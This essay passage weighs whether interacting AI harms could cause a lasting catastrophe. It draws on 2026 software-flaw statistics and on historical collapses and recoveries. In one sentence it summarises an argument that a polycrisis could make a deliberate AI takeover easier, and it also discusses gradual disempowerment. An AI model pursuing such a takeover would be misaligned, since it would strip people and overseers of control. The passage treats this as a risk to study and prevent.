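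But these participants had agreed to talk to an AI, and most people are not eager to discuss tax policy with a chatbot run by someone they don't know. Bales thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. AI can also correct false beliefs. In a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

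Short experiments may miss the effects of years of AI use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through repetition and feedback between people and AI systems, even if no single exchange breaks a rule. If so, researchers would need to follow the same people for years to detect it, and ideally compare them with similar people who rarely use AI.

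Surveys show no collapse in trust that we could blame on AI. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years. Trust in government is very low in some countries, but the decline often began long ago. The Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, compared with 77% in 1964. Most of that fall happened before AI chatbots were available. Whatever its cause, low trust would still make an AI-related crisis harder to manage.

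### Exhausted capacity in software security

Dealing with one emergency takes people and money away from others. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peaks left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. He also mentions "disaster fatigue", in which a series of disasters wears people down until they no longer make good use of the resources they have.

Software security became a test of this idea in 2026, because AI suddenly made it much easier to find flaws that attackers could use. Security researchers record such flaws in a public catalogue known as CVE. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by mid-November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, though some of it has other causes, such as cataloguers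 adding old records (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

The increase was much larger than specialists had expected. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, gave a median forecast of about 59,000 flaws for the year, with a range reaching up to nearly 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By June it expected about 66,000. Bales assumes that people can keep up with the pace of change, but experts in this field struggled even to predict it a few months ahead.

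Repair fell behind discovery. Anthropic has used its AI to search widely used open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and it publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on security, quoted the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
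| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog may not need fixing, because reports can be mistaken. VulnCheck found more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger, and five supposed flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, turned out to be one. But false reports also take up overworked volunteers' time. Human checking of candidate flaws has been slow too. Outside security firms had reviewed only about 6,400 of Anthropic's nearly 38,000.

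Clubic reports that the share of flaws used by attackers has stayed at about 1.4%. If exhausted capacity were already causing a breakdown, that share should have grown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives a similar figure for flaws found with AI in the first half of the year, with attackers having used 14 out of 1,061.

If the number of flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share of them, they still exploit about twice as many. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about two-thirds higher than for 2025. The US government's list of exploited flaws showed no increase as of July, probably in part because different organisations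 count different things. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication of a flaw to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

Large companies have coped best, often by using AI themselves. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Anthropic reports that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Others have coped by doing less. In June the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines for repairs and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers were already using and machines exposed to the internet. The maintainer of curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team. Since October the team has handled only serious flaws in private, and people must report lesser ones in public.

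These changes suggest that defenders are adapting, but under strain. FIRST expected the workload of people who maintain software to roughly double in 2026, while the workload of those who install the fixes on live systems stayed steady, because few flaws need urgent action. The head of France's cybersecurity agency was more pessimistic, warning in March that defenders were losing the battle. The number of flaws fixed can't show which view is right, since, as Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, it is a misleading measure when some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

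The episode supports the claim that AI can overload the people who respond to harm, but it gives little support to the claim that overload leads to rapidly growing damage, at least over one year. It was also easier to handle than a polycrisis would be, because security teams could concentrate on software while hospitals, courts and banks were working fairly normally. The AI that created the extra work could also help to do it, whereas it is less clear that AI could help a government that has lost public trust.

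### From serious harm to permanent harm

Even if separate harms combined into the worst crisis in a century, people might recover from it. Both arguments are weakest in explaining why they would not. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and notes that Covid spread quickly from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

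Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but it gives little reason to think the effects would be permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level in 2021. The connections between countries that spread the disease also helped the recovery, since scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks and factories in several countries made the vaccines.

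Recovery from a worldwide collapse would be slower and less certain than recovery from a regional one, because no unaffected region could send engineers, food and spare parts, or people to move in and rebuild. But Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why nobody would ever restore the power in her story, even though the power stations would still exist and many of the people who ran them would still be alive.

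Most of Bales's case that the harm could be permanent rests on outcomes other than collapse. He thinks a polycrisis could allow a few people or states to take almost all power, lead people to hand over so much to AI that they can't take control back, or make a deliberate AI takeover easier. These outcomes are more convincing than a ruined world that never rebuilds, because in each of them something actively prevents recovery.

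However, the two halves of Bales's argument are in some tension. The interactions weaken governments, while a lasting dictatorship needs a government strong enough to control its population. He recognises this and suggests that weakness might come first and allow a coup, or that some states might grow weaker while others grew stronger. Both are possible, but each adds another condition that must hold.

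The overall risk depends heavily on how likely a worldwide crisis is to become permanent. For example, if there were a 50% chance of several serious AI harms at once, a 30% chance that they then combined into a worldwide crisis, and a 2% chance that such a crisis became permanent, the total risk would be 0.3%. Changing only the last figure to 20% would raise the total to 3%, and changing it to 0.1% would lower it to 0.015%. Two people could therefore agree about disinformation, jobs and cyberattacks and still give estimates 200 times apart. Interactions between harms can also matter indirectly, by reducing the chance of recovery from a catastrophe with another cause.

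### Dampening, stronger institutions and adaptation

Some effects of AI could reduce the harm done by others. Bales concedes in a footnote that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which could reduce other harms. He also accepts that AI could make governments more capable. For instance, a government that used it to catch tax fraud would have more money for emergencies. Bales leaves these possibilities out because he is studying how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe has to include them.

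Jedlička makes this criticism at greater length, arguing that Kasirzadeh's scenario and similar ones include only feedback that strengthens the risks, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them and organise. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts had little lasting effect on the use of the machines, but they make it hard to believe that a population would quietly accept losing its work and influence.

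Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and says that a society's capacity to correct itself declines as disruptions build up, but she doesn't explain why it would decline faster than people could rebuild it. In her scenario, AI also spreads in much the same way everywhere, whereas Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ. If one region regulated AI badly, another might avoid its mistakes and later help it recover.

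But resistance could also do damage. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their work to it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI might cause great disruption before such AI arrived, which he calls a "social singularity". His criticism makes a smooth decline look less likely, but it doesn't show that the future would be safe, because a society might escape gradual disempowerment through a civil war.

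Another reason for doubt is that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's largest economic and social effects would take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. A hospital can't hand over diagnosis as soon as a better model comes out, because it has to deal with regulators, insurers, staff and old computer systems. These delays give people time to notice problems.

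The same delays can slow the response. A criminal can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need months to test and install a fix. Slow institutions therefore protect society better from harms that depend on official adoption, such as lost medical skills, than from harms that outsiders can cause alone. Kapoor and colleagues describe existing institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks. They warn against preserving every present arrangement, since that would also block improvements.

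Their position fits the evidence from software security fairly well. Defenders avoided a disaster in 2026 partly by changing deadlines, reporting rules and ways of working. Such adaptation takes effort, and a society that assumed it would happen automatically might not make the effort in time.

### Signs that resilience is falling

Kasirzadeh leaves open which warning signs would show that a society was approaching a tipping threshold. One sign that ecologists and climate scientists already use is that, as a system nears such a threshold, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances (Scheffer et al., 2009, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*).

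In a simple model, a disturbance shrinks by the same proportion every month. If half of it remains after each month, the system recovers from most shocks quickly. If nine-tenths remains, the disturbance takes more than six months to shrink by half, and new shocks arrive before old ones have faded. With shocks of the same size, the system's typical swings would be about twice as large as in the first case. Researchers could therefore look for slower recoveries and larger swings, even if the system's average state still seemed fine.

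For AI harms, useful measurements might include the following:

| What to measure | Sign of falling resilience | Sign of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of serious software flaws | Repairs take longer, and attackers use a growing share of flaws | The backlog shrinks, or grows only among minor flaws |
| Recovery from power cuts and computer failures | Similar failures take longer to put right each year | Staff restore services faster, including without AI |
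| Trust after a scandal or a convincing fake | Trust stays low after officials correct the record | Trust returns within months |
| Disputes about jobs | More disputes end in violence or deadlock | More end in agreements that both sides keep |
| Emergencies that happen together | One crisis regularly delays the response to another | Organisations lend each other staff and equipment |

The last row is the most relevant to a polycrisis, because a society could handle each kind of emergency well on its own and still fail when several came at once. Governments could test for this with exercises in which a cyberattack, a disease outbreak and a wave of false news happen in the same week. If they repeated the exercise every few years, they could see whether the response was getting slower.

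No single measure would be enough to test the accumulative hypothesis. Help Net Security points out that the number of published flaws may fall only because the people who publish them are on holiday. Some of Anthropic's totals fell in November because the company had stopped counting duplicate and withdrawn reports, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Large crises are also rare and differ from each other, so establishing a trend from real events alone could take decades. Slower recovery in several unrelated areas at once, despite more staff and better tools, would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a bad year in any one of them.

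## What past collapses show about recovery

No worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so most evidence about recovery comes from smaller societies that collapsed or suffered disasters centuries ago. Their outcomes varied widely. Greeks lost the use of writing for about 400 years after their palaces fell, while England kept its king, courts and taxes after plague killed roughly half its people within three years.

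### How researchers measure collapse

Many archaeologists use Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A society can lose some signs of complexity, such as specialised jobs or public building, and keep the rest.

In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of collapse over the past 5,000 years, Kemp (2025) distinguishes the breakdown of a government, the breakdown of an economy and a large loss of population. He uses the term "societal collapse" only when all three happen together, fairly quickly, and last a long time. Loss of technology also needs to be measured separately, because people can lose a skill without their population falling, or keep it through a disaster that kills half of them.

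Political breakdown is the easiest to date, since coins, inscriptions and lists of kings stop. Population loss is much harder to trace. Archaeologists count houses, burials and datable objects, but these also become scarcer when people leave a city for wooden farmhouses that rot away. *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp's essay on who gained from past collapses, points out that Syria's civil war killed around 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million. An archaeologist in the distant future might mistake many of the displaced for dead. Written records can mislead too. One estimate of the deaths in China's An Lushan rebellion (755 to 763) fell from 36 million to 13 million once its compiler allowed for problems with the census.

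The table compares five cases. The population figures are rough, and some could be badly wrong.

| Case | Main decline | Population | Government | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, Late Bronze Age | About 1200 to 1100 BCE | Perhaps 40% to 60% lower | Palace kingdoms disappeared; city-states emerged by the 700s BCE | Lost for about 400 years |
| Western Roman Empire | 395 to 476 CE | City of Rome down by about 97% over a longer period; other regions uncertain | New kingdoms took over within decades | Survived, with fewer readers |
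| Southern Maya lowlands | About 750 to 950 CE | Very large fall, with no full recovery before the Spanish conquest | Royal courts never returned to most cities | Survived further north |
| Black Death in Europe | 1347 to 1351 | A third to a half died; recovery took roughly 150 to 300 years | Survived | Survived |
| The Americas | 1492 to about 1650 | Perhaps 90% lower | European empires replaced most large states | Maya script died out under Spanish rule |

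### The Late Bronze Age and the loss of writing

In the 1200s BCE, the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean traded metal and grain, exchanged letters and arranged marriages between their royal families. A century later, most of this network was gone. The palaces of Mycenaean Greece had burned, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey had broken into small states, and Egypt had survived but lost much of its power. Popular accounts often date the collapse to 1177 BCE, but *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) treats that year as a rough marker for a process that took decades.

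Greek scribes had used a script called Linear B almost entirely to keep palace accounts. A few dozen people wrote the tablets found in the palace at Pylos. When the palaces fell, nobody needed the accounts, and the scribes had no reason to train successors. Greeks forgot the script, and no one could read it again until 1952. But they kept their language, gods, farming, weaving and pottery, because ordinary households carried these on without a palace.

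Recovery came partly from abroad. Phoenician cities, on the coast of what is now Lebanon, had survived the crisis and went on trading and writing. By about 750 BCE Greeks had adapted the Phoenician alphabet, which had far fewer signs than the old palace script and was easier to learn. They used it for poems, laws and jokes on drinking cups as well as accounts. Their population was growing again by then, and they were founding city-states rather than restoring the old palace system.

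### The western Roman Empire

One emperor still ruled the whole Roman Empire in early 395, but by 476 the west had none. The effect on people's lives depended heavily on where they lived. Kemp imagines a woman born in Britain in 360, who would have grown up with coins, market towns and Roman soldiers and seen them all disappear by the age of sixty. An aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected the taxes.

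The city of Rome shrank from around a million people to about 30,000 and did not reach a million again until around 1930, but the size of one city is a poor measure of a civilisation. Rome had grown far beyond what the land around it could feed, and it gave out free grain, much of it from North Africa. When the grain stopped, many people moved away.

A society can lose a basic skill for centuries while its neighbours still practise it. Potters in Britain stopped using the wheel in the fifth century, and it didn't return for nearly 300 years, even though potters across the Channel still used it. Britain probably lacked enough customers with money to support a full-time potter.

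Several groups rebuilt different parts of the Roman world. Germanic kings kept some Roman law and officials. The eastern empire, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until 1453 and preserved much of Greek literature, while scholars in Baghdad translated Greek works of science and medicine into Arabic. Monks in western Europe copied Latin books, especially under Charlemagne and his successors around 800, but his empire soon broke up. *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that successive western powers fell before reaching Rome's level. Large western states with professional officials and extensive learning took most of a thousand years to return.

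### The Classic Maya

The Maya cities of the southern lowlands, in what is now Guatemala and neighbouring countries, declined over about two centuries. Their kings put up stone monuments with exact dates, so archaeologists can follow the decline city by city. Tikal's last dated monument is from 869, and the last in the region is from 909. Many cities were almost empty a few generations later.

Researchers have blamed collapse on drought, worn-out soil, epidemics, war between cities and conflict between social classes. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, questions all such single-cause explanations because societies have usually survived the same problem many times before. The Maya, for example, had been storing water and fighting their neighbours for centuries. An explanation also has to show why they could no longer cope, which probably requires studying how several problems affected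 each other.

Maya civilisation survived the loss of its great southern cities. Chichén Itzá, in the north, reached its height as they emptied, and Maya scribes went on writing books on astronomy and ritual. Several million people speak Mayan languages today. But nobody rebuilt the great southern cities in the six centuries before the Spanish arrived, though some people still lived in the region. Trade had moved towards the coast, and families who had settled elsewhere had little reason to return.

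Cahokia, near modern St Louis, is an even clearer example of a city that never recovered. It had 10,000 to 15,000 people at its height around 1050 to 1100 and lost half of them within fifty years of the first signs of trouble. Just over a century later, the city and a large area around it were empty. Its rulers had practised human sacrifice on a large scale, so its former inhabitants may not have wanted it back. Kemp notes that much of the wider culture survived in later Native American communities, although they had no stories about the city.

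### The Black Death

Plague reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of its people in about four years. That is probably a larger share than died in most of the famous collapses, yet no major European state fell because of it. In June 1349, with the plague still spreading, the English government ordered labourers to accept their pre-plague wages. The law was harsh and largely failed, but the government was still able to issue it and try to enforce it.

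The Black Death also killed huge numbers of bishops, judges and craftsmen, but each kind of work had many practitioners spread across many towns, so enough usually survived to train others. Fields, tools and buildings were intact. Real wages for English labourers roughly doubled over the next century because workers were scarce. Population took far longer to recover, partly because the plague kept coming back. England had about 4.8 million people in 1348 and didn't reach that number again until the early 1600s.

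A functioning state did not guarantee a good recovery. Egypt also lost a large share of its people, and its rulers stayed in power, but the historian Stuart Borsch argues that it fared much worse than England. Its farms depended on a network of canals and dykes that needed a lot of labour every year. With too few workers to maintain it, the network decayed and harvests fell. An English village could farm its best fields and let the rest go to grass, but an irrigation system may fail altogether if too few people maintain it. A power grid is more like the irrigation system in this respect.

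### The Americas after 1492

Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 vary widely, but many researchers put it in the tens of millions and think it fell by around 90%. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, while the Aztecs were at war with Spanish invaders and their many local allies. The Aztec capital fell the next year. More epidemics followed in the 1540s and 1570s, and war, forced labour and hunger made each one deadlier.

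Europeans had survived the Black Death under their own rulers and laws. In Mexico and Peru, conquerors took control while people were still dying. Labour was scarce there too, but Spanish officials could often force survivors to work, and moved them into new towns where they were easier to tax and convert. In 1562 a Spanish friar burned dozens of Maya books. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom survived until 1697.

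People did preserve some of what they had. Indigenous nobles ran many Mexican towns under Spanish rule and kept records in their own language, Nahuatl, using the Latin alphabet. About 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Incas. Mexico now has far more people than in 1492, and by population or output it recovered long ago. But the people of the Americas had lost the freedom to act as well as most of their population. The survivors could not decide which institutions to restore, so by the standard of self-government they did not recover. The deaths alone can't explain this, since Europe's survivors kept their own institutions.

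### Databases of crises and states

Five cases can't establish how often societies recover, especially when writers have chosen them for being dramatic. Several teams have tried to be more systematic. The researchers behind Seshat, the largest database on global history, compiled a list of 168 past crises, deliberately including lesser-known ones. They recorded consequences such as civil war, epidemics, population loss and the fall of a ruler. The combinations varied so much that the team concluded there was no typical crisis, and the presence of one consequence was little help in predicting the others. This variation is a good reason to distrust any single historical parallel with AI.

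Across 23 regions in Seshat's records, the change from early farming to a highly organised pre-industrial society typically took about 2,500 years. Recovery should usually be faster, because survivors keep crops, animals and methods that the first farmers had to develop. People did not have to start from the beginning in any of the five cases above.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues studied whether 324 pre-modern states became more fragile with age. They used survival analysis, a method from medicine for studying how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity might explain the rise, but the analysis of lifespans doesn't test these explanations. In Washington State University's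 *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Tim Kohler, one of the team, describes droughts and other catastrophes as triggers that may or may not cause collapse, depending on a society's internal condition.

An earlier study of 42 empires found that the risk stayed the same at every age, so the question isn't settled. States that fell within a few years are also less likely to have left records, which could make young states look safer than they were. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) mistakes the age at which the risk stopped rising for an average lifespan. Kemp's book gives the average lifespan of a state as 326 years.

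The larger problem is that many of the endings in the data were not collapses, as Kemp himself warns. The data come from MOROS, his collection of start and end dates for more than 440 states. A coup or a new dynasty can count as an ending, and so can Rome's change from republic to empire, which had little effect on most farmers. The collection leaves out the Maya because of uncertainty about their dates or whether they formed a state. For now, it is mainly evidence about how long governments last, but Kemp hopes to add what happened after each ending, which would make it much more useful for studying recovery.

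### Does repeated disaster build resilience?

The best comparative evidence on recovery concerns population. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied 16 regions over 30,000 years, using thousands of radiocarbon dates from charcoal, bone and other remains. More people leave more remains, so the number of dates from each period gives a rough index of population. The team found 154 downturns, which were periods when this index fell clearly below the region's long-term growth trend.

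The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 downturns lasted more than 500. The team scored recovery by comparing the index at the start of each downturn (*b*), at its lowest point (*x*) and at its end (*e*).

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

If the index fell from 100 to 50 and stood at 89 when the downturn ended, the score would be about 0.64, the median. A region with that score had typically made up nearly four-fifths of its loss. But 86% of downturns ended with the index below its starting value, often because another downturn soon followed.

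Regions with more frequent downturns lost less and recovered more. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned more about their land, strengthened ties with their neighbours and passed on the habits that had worked. If they are right, a society whose AI systems had run its hospitals and power grid smoothly for fifty years might be badly prepared if those systems failed, because few people would have practice coping without them.

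However, part of the correlation may come from how the team measured frequency. For each downturn, they divided the number of downturns the region had had so far by the length of that downturn. A region's fourth downturn would get a frequency ten times higher if it lasted 40 years than if it lasted 400. Short downturns also leave less time for the population to fall, so they would tend to look both frequent and mild even if nobody had learned anything. The index also can't distinguish death from migration, and it contains no information about governments or skills.

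### Did collapse help ordinary people?

Kemp argues that many collapses were good for most of the people who lived through them. He replaces the word "civilisation" with "Goliath", meaning a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their labour and energy. Most early states, he says, taxed farmers heavily, enslaved many people and gave them little in return. When these states fell, farmers kept more of their grain, ate more meat and moved away from crowded, unhealthy cities. In his view, histories make collapse look worse than it was because rulers and their scribes wrote them. An Egyptian text about the fall of the Old Kingdom, for instance, contains long complaints that poor people now own beds and tombs.

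His main physical evidence is height, since well-fed and healthy children grow taller. Mycenaean kings were about 6 cm taller than their subjects, and men's heights rose across the eastern Mediterranean after the Bronze Age states fell. People in Italy had been growing taller before the Roman Empire, but the increase slowed under the empire, leaving them 8 cm shorter than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. After Rome fell, people across continental Europe grew taller again, and their skeletons show fewer signs of disease and tooth decay.

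Somalia is his modern example. A decade after its government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth were 30% lower than under the old dictatorship, infant mortality was 24% lower and extreme poverty had fallen by almost 20%. Most measures improved faster than in more stable neighbouring countries, though school enrolment and adult literacy declined.

This evidence counts against the idea that life without an empire is always miserable, but it has several weaknesses. Trends in height can't continue for ever, so the 8 cm figure is partly a guess about what would have happened without Rome. Kemp also accepts that some of the gains came because fewer workers were left and could demand more, which benefited only the survivors. The Somali comparison similarly leaves out the famine of the early 1990s, which killed more than 200,000 people. Somalis also had help from a world that hadn't collapsed, including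 money from relatives abroad and imported medicines.

Skeletons can also be difficult to interpret. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* compared teeth and age at death in people buried between about 1000 and 1540. Among those who died before thirty, people with signs of severe hunger in childhood had lived longer than people without them, but among those who died later, the pattern was reversed. Signs of hardship in a skeleton can mean that a person had poor health, or that they were strong enough to survive what killed others.

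Other critics think Kemp is too one-sided about states. Otchere (2026), in *‘Goliath's Curse’*, calls Kemp's account of how states arose debatable, but accepts that the rise of these hierarchies mattered a great deal. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum essay, the essayist agrees that some collapses were a net benefit but maintains that the fall of Rome set civilisation back for a long time. Rome's fall could have both helped ordinary people and set civilisation back, since farmers' children might have eaten better while hardly anyone could build an aqueduct.

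### Why Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse

Kemp doesn't think people today would benefit from a collapse. He told the German newspaper taz, in *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*, that we should prevent every kind of societal collapse and not accept it as inevitable. He thinks today's societies belong to one global system, unlike past empires, which were regional. A failing state today might also use nuclear weapons or lose control of them. Even at Rome's height, about 90% of its people lived in the countryside and could often feed themselves. More than half the world now lives in cities, and in rich countries only a few percent of workers farm.

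These reasons are persuasive, but none of them shows that a collapse would be permanent. His publisher, Penguin, says a future collapse would likely be "global, swift and irreversible", but there is no historical example of a collapse that was all three. Global connections also help with recovery, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay points out. Western Europe after 1945 and the former Soviet bloc after 1989 both had a working world economy to trade with and borrow from.

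There is also some tension in Kemp's use of history. He argues that ancient collapses are relevant because the modern world has more of the same ingredients, such as hierarchy, dense population and energy use. But he also thinks these have grown so much that collapse, which once helped ordinary people, would now be a disaster for them. If the difference is that large, other patterns from the ancient world may have changed too. Scheffer's team left out recent states partly because they thought modern states behave fundamentally differently, though Scheffer says the old causes of instability remain relevant.

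Kemp favours citizens' assemblies and leaders who will scrap nuclear weapons and break up technology monopolies. The Irish Times (2025) called these remedies admirable but far too vague, and said he was better at diagnosing the problem than at solving it.

### What the historical record leaves out

Historians know most about societies that built in stone and wrote things down. A village society that declined and recovered within fifty years might leave no trace of its decline or recovery. Invaders may also have conquered some states that were about to collapse, which historians would then record as conquests rather than collapses. But invasions and raids caused some collapses that wouldn't happen in a more peaceful world, so it is unclear whether the record makes collapse look too rare or too common.

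The historical record can't include a collapse that permanently ended complex society everywhere, because nobody would be compiling the record today if one had happened. Humanity's recovery from every past collapse is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although it still shows that recovery from regional collapse is possible and fairly common.

Past recoveries also depended heavily on outsiders. Greeks got their alphabet from Phoenicians, and western Europeans recovered many Greek texts through Constantinople and the Arab world. After a global collapse, survivors would have no unaffected neighbours. They would have an enormous number of printed books, which no ancient society had, but they would also need practice to acquire the skills those books describe.

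### Which lessons apply to slow decline

The ancient cases are most useful for thinking about lost skills. Linear B disappeared because a small group of scribes practised it for one kind of employer, while farming survived because almost everyone did it. If only a few large hospitals still taught doctors to read scans without AI, that skill would be more like Linear B than farming. British pottery shows that a skill can stay lost even when people nearby could teach it. A health service with textbooks and access to foreign experts might still not rebuild the skill, because no one would pay for doctors who were slower than the machines.

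There is some evidence that societies weaken slowly from within before they suddenly break down. In the American Southwest, researchers can date much of the building by Pueblo farming communities to the year. Before all but one of these communities' major upheavals, building activity had shown signs of declining stability for decades, including slower recovery from small disturbances. Drought often seems to have triggered the upheavals, but communities had survived droughts before. This supports watching how quickly a society recovers from minor problems, though the Pueblo case may be a poor guide to how a modern state weakens.

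Past collapses are a much weaker guide to recovery from concentrated power. In most ancient collapses, rulers lost power and farmers could move away to escape taxes. Gradual disempowerment through AI would leave the rulers, or the systems they relied on, stronger than before, and people might have nowhere to go. Every state in history has eventually ended, which is mildly reassuring, but outside enemies often brought them down, and a world government would have none. The Americas after 1492 are a closer parallel than Rome because a new power hindered recovery there. That parallel is also imperfect, since the conquest was violent and the people of Mexico and Peru could see who had conquered them.

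Even a successful recovery would probably take longer than a human lifetime. People born in Greece in 1150 BCE died long before writing returned there, and people born in England during the plague died long before its population recovered. Countries that kept training doctors and engineers to work without AI could speed up recovery by teaching the others, much as the Phoenicians taught the Greeks the alphabet.

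## Whether an industrial civilisation could be rebuilt

After a worldwide collapse of industry, survivors would have no outside help, but they would have the machines, scrap metal and books of a much richer society than any that had collapsed before. Opinions differ widely on whether their descendants would ever rebuild industry. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%.

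Luisa Rodriguez has probably spent more time on this question than anyone else. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She also drafted a study of whether they might live on without industry until a later disaster killed them. She published that draft more than two years after writing it, warning that parts of it were probably wrong and that she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely.

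### Would enough people survive?

By collapse, Rodriguez means that nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government fail together for more than six months. She considered three cases:

| Killed at the start | Other damage | Survivors at the start | Survivors some years later | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Perhaps 10 to 100 million | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
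| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | 800,000 | Perhaps tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

She thinks extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors.

Much depends on the length of what Rodriguez calls the grace period, when people could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm or fish. She estimates that these supplies would last billions of people several months to a year, and that most would then die in the fight over what remained. A few hundred million people might have enough for up to a decade, and 800,000 could not eat all the food before it spoiled. These figures are very rough. In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill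 us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said that the stocks would last only a week or two if half the world's people survived.

Rodriguez thinks 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the world, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Some inherited diseases are more common among them, but their numbers grew quickly. If 800,000 survivors were scattered across the world in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She thinks many bands would meet within a generation, unless they avoided each other for fear of disease.

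The survivors would die out only if every group did. If 800,000 people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 80 would be 0.9 to the power of 80, or about 1 in 5,000. If each group's chance were 99%, the chance of losing all 80 would be about 45%. Rodriguez considers 90% the highest plausible chance of dying out for a group of that size.

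These calculations assume that the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of an event that killed every group, such as years of worldwide harvest failure, extinction would be at least 5% likely however many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that links between the groups' fates would raise the risk, but she points out that scattered groups would have different weather, diseases and neighbours.

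She says she spent only five to ten hours on how people would feed themselves, and about one hour on whether small bands would find each other. Her conclusion about survival still seems right, because so few people would need to live. Her first case may be too pessimistic. One reader pointed out that if half of humanity died and nothing else was damaged, the survivors could run the better half of the farms and power stations. Another replied that in such a deadly pandemic people might be too frightened to go to work.

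### Food

Between one and two billion people farm mainly to feed themselves, and many could keep farming without fuel or electricity. Rodriguez cites estimates that traditional farming could support up to three billion people, while hunting and gathering could support only about 10 million.

Survivors would have crops from every continent, and seed vaults hold many of the older varieties. Farmers could fertilise their fields with potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. Rodriguez argues in the stagnation draft that with good crop rotation and fairly simple tools, one farmer could feed five other people, about as many as in Britain after its agricultural revolution. Those five could then make tools, teach or mine coal.

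In some ways farming would be harder than in 1750. Farmers then had harnesses, ploughs and animals trained to pull them, which most farms in rich countries no longer have. The world has about a billion cattle, but survivors might eat the ones they would later need for ploughing. Cuba replaced machines with oxen after the Soviet Union fell, but breeding them took years. Without artificial fertiliser and pesticides, some modern crops may also do worse than older varieties. The large deposits of bird droppings that once supplied phosphorus are mostly gone, though farmers managed without them for most of history.

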